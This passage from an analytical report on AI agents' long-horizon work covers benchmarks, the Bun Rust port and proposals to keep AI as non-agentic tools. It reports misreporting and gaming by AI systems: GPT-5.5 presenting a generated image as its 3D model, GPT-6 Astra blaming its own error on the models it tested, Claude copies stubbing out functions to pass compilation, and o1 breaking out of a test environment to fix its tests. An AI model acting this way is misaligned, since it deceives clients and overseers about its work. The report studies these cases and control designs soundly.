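Human hours are also a poor measure of how long such a project is for a model. An illustrator may spend ten hours on brushwork that an image generator produces in one step, so a ten-hour illustration may involve fewer dependent steps for the model than a one-hour database repair. The flat line shows that, across very mixed work, differences in skill outweigh the effect of length. It doesn't prove that models can keep going through long chains of steps. Length does predict failure on METR's tasks, which are more alike because they come mostly from software and neighbouring fields.

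### Judging the work takes the same skills as doing it

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated agent that opened both sets of files and judged whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two models not used in that adjustment, it accepted far more work than human graders had: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

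The automated judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and people accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An automated judge like this can therefore indicate which model is better while being badly wrong about how good either one is.

An AI judge tends to miss mistakes made by an agent built on the same technology, and one project shows how this could happen. A client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model with no surface textures. It then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it as if it showed the 3D model. To catch this, a judge would have to open the 3D file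 in the right program and inspect the geometry, and AI agents are still weak at operating such programs.

Undetected failures also make an agent less useful to an employer. Mazeika and colleagues define a measure of savings called autoflation, which assumes that a client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each project:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, AI cost) / Σ human cost

The autoflation formula counts the AI cost as infinite when the AI fails, so the client falls back on the human. Suppose a professional charges $600 for each of 100 projects, and an agent charges $100 per attempt and succeeds on 16. The total falls from $60,000 to $52,000, an autoflation of 13%. But the formula leaves out the 84 failed attempts. A client who tried the agent on every project would pay another $8,400 for those, bringing the bill to $60,400, which is more than he would have spent without the agent.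 He would also have to find someone to identify the 16 successes. He would avoid much of this cost if the agent could detect its own failures or if he knew which projects suited it.

### What happened when Epoch tested its own work

Epoch AI has run a test that is closer to an office job. It began in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks that Epoch AI staff had done, mostly from his own work. The agents failed all three. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the idea to other jobs at the institute.

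Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would receive. It made one attempt at each task, without human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements on Epoch's marking scheme. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. None of the work was good enough to use without revision. Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but still made a chart with too much information to get its point across, while an Epoch designer given the same task made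 a simple one.

GPT-6 Astra made its worst mistake in a pilot experiment, a small trial meant to show whether a larger study is worth doing. Astra had to evaluate some other models, and it set too low a limit on how much text they could write in each run (their token budget). In 22% of the runs, the model reached the limit partway through its working and returned no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

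Suppose 22 of 100 runs hit the limit before giving an answer, and 60 of the other 78 were correct. Accuracy is 60% if the unfinished runs count as wrong and 77% if they are left out. The 60% is probably too low, because some of the unfinished runs would have reached the right answer. The 77% is probably too high, because models are most likely to hit the limit on the hardest questions. The experimenter can't calculate the true figure from these results and has to raise the limit and repeat the runs. Counting unfinished runs as wrong would also distort comparisons between models, because one that reasons at length would look worse than one that guesses quickly.

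Astra finished the experiment and noted that answers were missing, but it attributed the gaps to the models it was testing and overlooked its own settings. A careful researcher who found a fifth of her results blank would read a few of the failed runs before writing anything. More persistence would have made things worse, because a full-scale study with the same budget would have repeated the error at greater expense.

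Two features of the test make the models look worse than they might at work. The average excludes a simple charting task that Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The institute now partly automates that step. The models also had to get the work right alone, whereas a new employee can ask what her manager wants and normally gets comments on a first draft.

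Epoch's second round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees. That includes the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall capability.

### Most of the marks, few finished tasks

A model can meet most of the requirements of every task without fully completing any of the tasks. Suppose each task has ten requirements, and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per requirement, it completes about 1% of tasks. At 90%, it completes 35%, and at 97%, 74%. Real requirements are not independent, since a model that understands a brief will tend to meet several of them together. The arithmetic still explains how average scores can rise for a long time while people still have to fix everything the model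 produces, and why many tasks might then become fully automatic within a short period.

AA-Briefcase, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks from projects that would last several weeks, each with thousands of files such as emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

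Companies often publish scores that give credit for partly finished tasks, which are more flattering than scores that count only completed ones. On OSWorld 2.0, the successor to the desktop-computer test OSWorld, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores include partial credit, so Astra did not necessarily complete 72.6% of the tasks. Astra was also much faster, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with about 75 for Sol.

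Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam from assignments by working professionals. Yiyou Sun, one of its main authors, told a reporter that they wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2027. Results are reported both as the share of tasks completed and as a score with partial credit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about one task in four. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed a new record, 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2, at a twentieth of Fable's cost. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that this score gives partial credit, so it can't be compared with the one-in-four completion rate. Astra's score also covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only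 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

| Test | Leading result | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | Whole projects that a client would accept |
| AA-Briefcase | 3% (Claude Fable 5) | Tasks that meet every criterion |
| Epoch's staff tasks, October 2026 | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | Requirements met, on average |
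| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Tasks, with credit for partial completion |

GDPx focuses on work where customers are most likely to want the strongest models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. Fourteen specialist data companies helped make the tasks. The test omits industries such as government and property because Kan and colleagues expect AI's impact to be very uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they call it bad at software engineering. Because of the fields it covers, GDPx is a better guide to how well models do the work of expensive specialists than that of average office workers.

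### What goes wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the failures on the Remote Labor Index by what was wrong with the finished work. Their four groups, as quoted in The WinePress' *AI Bubble*, are damaged or unusable files, incomplete work such as videos that stop too early, poor quality, and files that contradict one another. These groups describe symptoms, but we need to know the cause of a failure to tell whether it has anything to do with agency. A video may stop too early because the agent couldn't operate the editing program, ran out of money, or never watched the result.

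Many failures, including those in music transcription, playtesting and much 3D work, come from difficulty with seeing, hearing and operating programs. In the index's early results, the work on which agents matched professionals included separating vocals from a recording, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. An agent can do all of these largely by writing code or text, or by calling a specialised generator. An agent that can't see that a ring's prongs are too crude may still have all the persistence it needs. These failures are irrelevant to agency, though they can still keep an agent from holding a job.

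Missing context is harder to classify. Sometimes a client has never written down what he wants, so no search would find it. In other cases, the facts may be available but scattered. On AA-Briefcase, weak models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results, while strong ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources. A more persistent agent might have found those details if it had known to look for them. ShellBench tests everyday errands in a simulated world of emails, calendars and chats. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that agents failed in 79.5% of cases to allow for a child who needed collecting from school.

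Long-horizon agency is defined to include noticing and repairing mistakes, so poor judgement of one's own work is a failure of agency. Astra's pilot experiment is a clear example, as is the optimism that the Center for AI Safety found in its working agents. A separate critic agent could find faults that the worker had overlooked, and the worker could then fix them, which suggests that some of the ability was already there. A scaffold can supply this self-criticism without any change to the model. It can't make the critic see better, so the critic would help less with the ring.

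GPT-5.5's bathroom picture fits none of these descriptions neatly. The agent lacked the skill to build a good 3D model, but it also submitted something that disguised the problem. An employee who did that would be untrustworthy, but she would have shown resourcefulness and initiative.

When a goal is open-ended, the hard part is deciding what a good result would be. Epoch's models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. OpenAI reports that the same model passes a set of legal assignments more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Both accounts may be right,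 because those assignments come with a detailed brief. Mowshowitz is giving an impression, but he says most of the user feedback was also negative.

A good employee can guess what a vague request is for, but this report doesn't count that skill as part of long-horizon agency. An agent could be a bad hire because it completely misunderstands its instructions, even if it can pursue the wrong goal with great competence for a month.

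Nobody has counted the failures by cause, so any estimate of how many are failures of agency is rough. On the Remote Labor Index, which has many design and video projects, perception and software probably account for a large share. Success there also hardly varies with how long the work takes a human, which suggests the same. At Epoch, where most of the work consists of text, code and data, poor judgement and unclear goals seem to matter more. An experiment could separate the causes better by having a person operate the programs and describe what is on the screen, but make no decisions. The remaining failures would not be due to perception or trouble using software. If this account of the causes is right, I expect scores on the index would rise considerably in such an experiment.

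### Whether a perfect score would mean a whole job

These tests may also be too easy because, like the ones Brand and Burnham reviewed, they are tidier than the jobs they imitate. For the Remote Labor Index, professionals supplied the briefs and files for projects they had already finished, so they knew what information the work required. The researchers went back to them if anything was missing. The researchers also excluded projects that involved dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. The projects don't include clients who change their minds or turn out to have meant something else.

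OpenAI has made the same concession about GDPval, its test of tasks from 44 occupations. In *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace*, Tangermann quotes the company as saying that real tasks are rarely "clearly defined with a prompt and reference files". Naam thinks this problem is inherent to benchmarks, because their designers need results they can mark as right or wrong and so tend to choose clear-cut tasks and leave out the messier parts of a job. OpenAI's newer internal version, GDPval v2, uses longer workflows from real projects, though the company still has to select those projects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor did.

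Another limit of the Remote Labor Index is that its projects are short. The median project takes one person about a day and a half. An employee does well over a hundred projects of that size in a year, several of them at once, and has to decide which can wait. Some of her most useful work is work nobody assigned. Passing every project in the index would show that a model could do the individual projects, but not that it could handle these other parts of the job. Epoch already has a model make some of its basic charts, but the newsletter that announced its October results also advertised design vacancies.

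Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, gave it something closer to a whole job. In one trial, described in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asked the model to turn a tiny programmable keyboard into a games console. He knew of no public instructions, so Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to light the keys and read the joystick, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. Mollick calls the model "almost" an AGI, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most actual jobs. In his experience, the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

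Mollick then told Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to parks and waterworks, which would tell them about projects before the contracts went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and it drew up prices and a marketing plan. A consultant would be pleased with that work, but to earn the $20,000 the model would still have to find subscribers, keep them, and change the plan if sales reps turned out not to want the newsletter.

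## Where models already work alone for days

Models already work for days or weeks with little help on some large software projects where a program can check almost everything that matters. These projects are the best evidence that models do not lack long-horizon agency in general. By contrast, no program can check whether sales reps will pay for Claude Fable 5.2's newsletter.

### Rebuilding programs from the outside

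Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a test, built with METR, that measures how large a software project AI can finish alone. An agent receives a working program it can run, the documentation and some example tests, but not the original code or internet access. Without either, it can't translate the program piece by piece, so it has to design a new one that behaves identically. The 25 targets include compression tools, interpreters for programming languages and software for biologists.

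Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and the copy must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one. The agent can run the visible tests repeatedly while it works. About a third are hidden, so a copy that only stored the right answers would fail. Epoch AI scores the finished code in a separate environment without the original program, to prevent an agent from running the original and passing off its output as its own. When Epoch explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

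Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Even the best copies of gotree failed one of the 2,001 tests, and Epoch's threshold is passing all of them. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

An agent can work for 19 days and still fail, so the overall score matters more than the longest run. Opus 4.7 had the best score in July 2026, at 56%, though The Decoder notes that every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

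All but a few of the programs are public, so models have probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering, and failed to rebuild some they apparently remembered. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, but Epoch doesn't rule out that it helped.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

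Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this can crash a program, and he was tired of worrying about them. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

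He began by talking to Claude for three hours about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. After a trial on three files, he set copies of Claude to work on all 1,448, with about 64 running at the peak. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for errors, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong.

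The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the Rust code took about two days. None of it worked yet, so most of the project was getting it to compile and then to pass Bun's existing tests. Copies of the model fixed about 16,000 compiler errors in parallel. After the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

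Sumner had to step in several times. Two minutes into the main run, the copies began interfering with one another's unsaved work, and he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked for code that compiled, and some copies replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Because of these corrections, the port is weaker evidence of long-horizon agency than a MirrorCode run, which runs without human intervention.

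Bun's tests contain over a million checks. Sumner confirmed that all of them were running and read much of the new code beside the old. The port still introduced 19 known faults, which his team has since fixed. In one, Claude had left a value of 64, marked in a comment as temporary, where the original program used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects reached the lower limit, but the tests missed the fault because they never stored that many names.

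Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so outside evidence is useful. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that its developers hadn't yet officially released. This supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic had been shipping the port to customers since June, apparently without many of them noticing. Another company, Prisma, tested the port on problems it had had with the old version, found them fixed, and launched a trial service that runs on the port.

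### An operating system from an empty folder

Anthropic says one of its engineers gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system, according to Hindustan Times. The model coordinated over 1,000 subagents, each handling part of the job, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows, login screen and installer.

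TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* repeats the account, and Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* mentions a video of the system running. Neither names anyone outside Anthropic who has tested the operating system. The achievement is probably real, because many parts have to work together before a laptop starts up. But an operating system that starts up can still be insecure or lose files after a month of use.

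The loose request also made the job easier, because almost any sensible design would do for an experiment. A company that wanted an operating system for its staff would have had preferences about the design, and the agents would have had to discover them.

### How checking makes long work possible

All of these agents had something to test their work against. Those in MirrorCode could compare their output with the original program's, and those working on Bun had the old code, a compiler and the tests. Those working on the operating system had no such exact target, but they could check whether it started up. A failed attempt usually wasted only computing time, and the agents rarely had to ask anyone what was wanted. Fable 5.2 had the same advantages when it produced its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

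Automatic checks can turn a long project into a series of short tasks, so that its length hardly affects the chance of success. Suppose a project has 100 pieces and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, it gets all 100 right about once in 38,000 projects. If a perfect test checks each piece and the agent can make up to five attempts, each with the same independent 90% chance of success, it fails all five on only one piece in 100,000. It then completes 99.9% of projects.

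Imperfect tests help too, but less. If the test passes one in ten faulty pieces, and the agent keeps trying until every piece passes, about 1.1% of the accepted pieces will be faulty. Only a third of projects will be free of faults. The length of project the agent can handle therefore depends on both how many faults it makes and how many the test misses.

### How much research the companies' agents do

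AI research only partly offers these advantages. A researcher can measure whether a change makes a model train faster, but no program can check whether her question was worth asking or whether her experiment answers it.

OpenAI's coding agents independently completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian news report on the company's November 2026 figures. They completed 35% of tasks that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%.

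Success rates varied much more by type of work than by task length. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring model training and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and evaluating models and 25% at writing code for inference (running finished models). The best and worst types of work differ by 54 percentage points, while the two task lengths differ by 11. However, all the tasks fit within a working day, and some types of work may involve longer tasks than others.

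Only some of these results fit the idea that agents do well where software can check the work. The low score on building training environments fits, because that work involves deciding what should count as success. But agents did worst on inference code, which engineers can test for speed and correctness, and they did well at answering technical questions, many of which have no automatic test. One possible reason for the low score on inference code is that it depends on in-house systems that models have little information about, but the figures can't confirm this.

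OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, increasing monitoring from a tenth of the work to half would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the models.

Researchers are giving more work to agents. OpenAI reported in September that its median researcher was using over $600 of model time a day by mid-August, and by October the figure was about $2,400. Agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher every day. But over two-thirds of the researchers run at least four agents at once, so this total isn't evidence that any one agent can work alone for days.

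People still supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's researchers. Some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas jointly with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Staff still considered themselves better than the agents at choosing what to investigate, though one doubted this would last long.

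Anthropic measures how much of its AI research Claude "leads", but its own models made the ratings. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a language model also judged the "open-ended" coding sessions Anthropic cited in June as evidence of self-improvement. AI judges can be far too generous, as the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index was.

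### Two papers that human experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues used human judges instead. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent, and had authors from the original paper review the agent's answer as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it started with. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model time and additional computing power for experiments.

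The agents handled the engineering well, although most of the colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own equipment. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory. But human reviewers scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

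The agents began with good ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but gave up on them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small, weak experiments. With over 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that nothing of the kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

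Another copy of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms largely matched those of the human experts. It also got both verdicts right, but so would a reviewer that rejected everything. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They rarely designed a new study, though that may be what is needed when a reviewer objects that the examples look hand-picked. Such an objection is harder to act on than a compiler error, which usually points to the faulty line and often lets the programmer see what to change.

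Some of the failures had little to do with scientific judgement. Both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review service, despite instructions to try it. A simple script could count the pages and send back any draft that was too long. Without such a check, the agents lost track of written instructions within a few days, which is a failure of long-horizon agency.

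Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. Their scaffold crashed 19 times across the two runs, and the agent lost some context each time. To see whether the scaffold had caused the papers' faults, the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days and produced a paper with many of the same faults.

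The experiment didn't test whether a person could answer either question in six days, and the original authors took months. A good doctoral student might also have produced a weak paper in six days, but probably wouldn't have stopped with most of the money unspent. The experiment also left out the strongest models. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the researchers couldn't test it properly.

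### Work that software can check

In other AI research, a program can score the result, for instance by timing how fast a small language model trains. Kirgis and colleagues cite several such projects in which agents beat human experts. The field is the same and many of the skills overlap, but in these projects the agent can use the score to check whether a change helped.

The evidence therefore suggests that agents do better on work that software can check than on work that needs judgement, and that this difference matters more than the length of the task. One agent almost perfectly rebuilt a program that would take an engineer weeks, while agents fell short on the everyday work of Epoch's staff. However, OpenAI's agents do somewhat worse on longer tasks, and their results on inference code suggest that being easy to test doesn't guarantee success.

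Models are also improving at work that people have to judge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. People can also make more work checkable by writing tests for it, or by dividing it up so that existing tests apply. Sumner turned a vague and daunting project into a list of compiler errors, and then into a list of failing tests. An accounts department could similarly test whether invoices match orders, but it would struggle to write a test for whether a client feels neglected.

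## Whether a reasoner can be kept from becoming an agent

When Sumner translated Bun, he decided how to divide the work, and copies of a model did each part. Some researchers want to keep powerful AI in roughly that role, answering questions and doing limited tasks while people or simple software decide what happens next. If the engineering claim from the first section is right, a developer could build such a system on purpose, but it would also have to stay that way once customers had it.

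Narrow reasoners that can't hold a job already exist, such as AlphaGo. But genius-level reasoning covers many fields, and a system that understands law, chemistry and people probably also knows a lot about how projects work.

### Services instead of a mind

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be an agent. He calls his alternative comprehensive AI services. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that produces a limited result for some task, using limited resources and time. In Drexler's example, an AI translator could be better than any human and know a great deal about the world, but its job would still end when it had translated the text.

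One of the AI services Drexler describes is the development of new services, so the collection could grow until it covered nearly everything people want done. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he said that "comprehensive" plays the same role in "comprehensive AI services" as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence". Some of the products in this picture are agents, but they don't drive progress.

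Drexler argues that high-level design consists of distinct subtasks that aren't agent-like, so people could design even a power station without an AI that has a long plan of its own. One service could propose layouts, another could estimate costs, and a third could look for faults, with an engineer choosing among the results. Drexler thinks human oversight adds value to such work and that competition gives firms little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. But he also warns that these services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

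Seven years later, the division of labour looks familiar. The copies that wrote, reviewed and corrected Bun's code each did a limited task and stopped. But one general model filled all those roles, and in other projects the same kind of model has also been the manager. The limits on each copy came from its instructions, which any customer can rewrite.

### A scientist without goals

A developer could instead build the limits into the model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a two-part system called Scientist AI. A world model generates theories that explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then gives the probability that a proposed answer to a question is true.

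Suppose the world model gives a 70% probability to the theory that frost cracked a bridge and 30% to the theory that bad steel did. A proposed repair would work 90% of the time if frost was the cause and 20% if steel was. The inference machine should then give the repair a 69% chance of working (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). It has no reason to prefer that the repair work.

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency depends on three things: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They think removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their design keeps intelligence, removes goals, and limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities. It also treats most human writing as evidence that somebody made a claim, so the system learns to explain people's goals without adopting them.

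In this report's terms, the design removes the disposition to pursue goals and restricts permission to act. But long-horizon agency is an ability, and much of it is part of the intelligence the designers want to keep. A very good Scientist AI could presumably predict what a competent project manager would do on the ninth day of a project that had gone wrong.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that he plans to demonstrate the method on open models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading ones. LawZero's research page also lists an experiment that used existing open models and didn't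 test the Scientist AI design. Researchers disturbed the models' internal processing of one sentence in the input, and the models could identify which sentence it was.

LawZero's main result so far is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. The argument requires training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Suppose a company trained several election forecasters, published their forecasts and kept the one that proved most accurate. The company might keep a forecaster that was accurate only because its forecast had swung the vote. In consequence-invariant training, the company would choose using a fixed set of past data, so a forecaster would gain nothing by influencing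 the vote.

The proof groups possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and gives this limit:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor would have to understate the danger consistently across many questions to cause serious harm. But nobody has measured R or C for a real system, and a single flaw could cause matching errors across many questions. Bengio and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that their argument for a tiny R is weaker if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises.

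Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that separates facts from claims must do, but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. Their proof also excludes agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. If a system needs to act, they would put the agency in a separate scaffold that people can read and audit.

### Why a tool might gain from acting

The argument over tools and agents is older than today's language models. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It works out the best route and displays it, and the driver can ignore it. An agent would work out the route and drive the car. Karnofsky argued that in most software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action.

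Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that taking actions also improves a system's calculations. A system learns more from fewer examples if it can choose them, and it answers better if it can decide what to look up and which parts of a problem need more computing. Training a system to make these choices well uses the same methods as training an agent.

A system can need far fewer tests when it chooses them itself. Suppose a material fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system has to find that temperature to within one degree. If somebody else picks the test temperatures at random, the system will need on the order of a thousand tests. If it picks them itself, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time. It will then need only ten tests, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves less than one.

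Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and just answer the question. This is true of the best possible systems if they have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof doesn't establish how large the difference is, or whether a company with a fixed budget would get a better mathematician by also training the model to act.

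The temperature search also needs very little agency. It takes ten decisions, all with the same purpose, and a short program could make them. Bengio and colleagues would allow such choices. Their system could search a database or run code if that made its answer to the current question more accurate, and they would train the part that chooses the search only for accuracy. Both sides accept that choosing helps, but they disagree about how well a system can reason if all its choices have to serve the current question. Hard research is the most difficult case for this limit, because answering one question can take months of choosing what to test next.

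### What training on long problems teaches

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and Gwern notes that it became superhuman only after playing against itself. Language models similarly learn to predict text first, and developers then improve their reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

In this second stage, a model may write pages of working before it answers. The program grades only the answer, but training makes the whole of a successful attempt more likely, including the working. Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times and stops to check its work in 20 attempts. Ten of those 20 succeed, as do eight of the other 80. The model checked its work in a fifth of all attempts but in more than half of the successful ones, so training on the successes will make it check more often without being told to.

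The same process can reward a model for making a plan, trying a simpler case first or abandoning a dead end. If the model can use tools during training, it also learns when to use them. A developer who trains a model this way to solve hard problems will therefore struggle to leave out planning and self-correction, which are part of long-horizon agency. In the running-total experiment, models trained to reason lasted much longer, which fits this account.

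Training can only reward habits that affect success on the training task, though. Solving mathematics problems gives a model no practice in asking a client what he meant or deciding which of three projects can wait. It may teach the model to persist through hours of calculation but not through weeks of ambiguous feedback. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were much better at engineering than at sticking with a promising idea.

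People also disagree about what this training does to a model's disposition. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that models become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to repair faulty tests. Drexler maintains that a system trained by reinforcement learning doesn't seek the reward itself, and that developers can use the method to train skills with a limited scope. The o1 example shows that a model can take initiative in completing an assigned task, but not that it would start projects unasked. A customer who supplies the goal, however, only needs the model to be able to achieve it.

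### How a loop makes an agent

A customer can turn a question-answerer into an agent with a scaffold that repeats four steps:

1. The software sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far, and asks for the next action.
2. The model answers with some text, such as the name of a file to open.
3. The software opens the file and adds its contents to the record.
4. The software asks again, until the model answers that the job is done.

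Scientist AI only answers questions, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and then doing it. A programmer could write the basic loop in an afternoon.

The loop works even if the model gives only probabilities. Suppose a salesman's software drafts three emails and queries the model for the chance that each will win a client. The model returns 20%, 35% and 60%, so the software sends the third email, waits for the reply, then drafts three more and repeats the process. The combined system pursues the sale even though the model has no preference about it. LawZero's guardrail would withhold answers that it rated too likely to cause harm, but it isn't meant to prevent ordinary useful work, so it should let these through.

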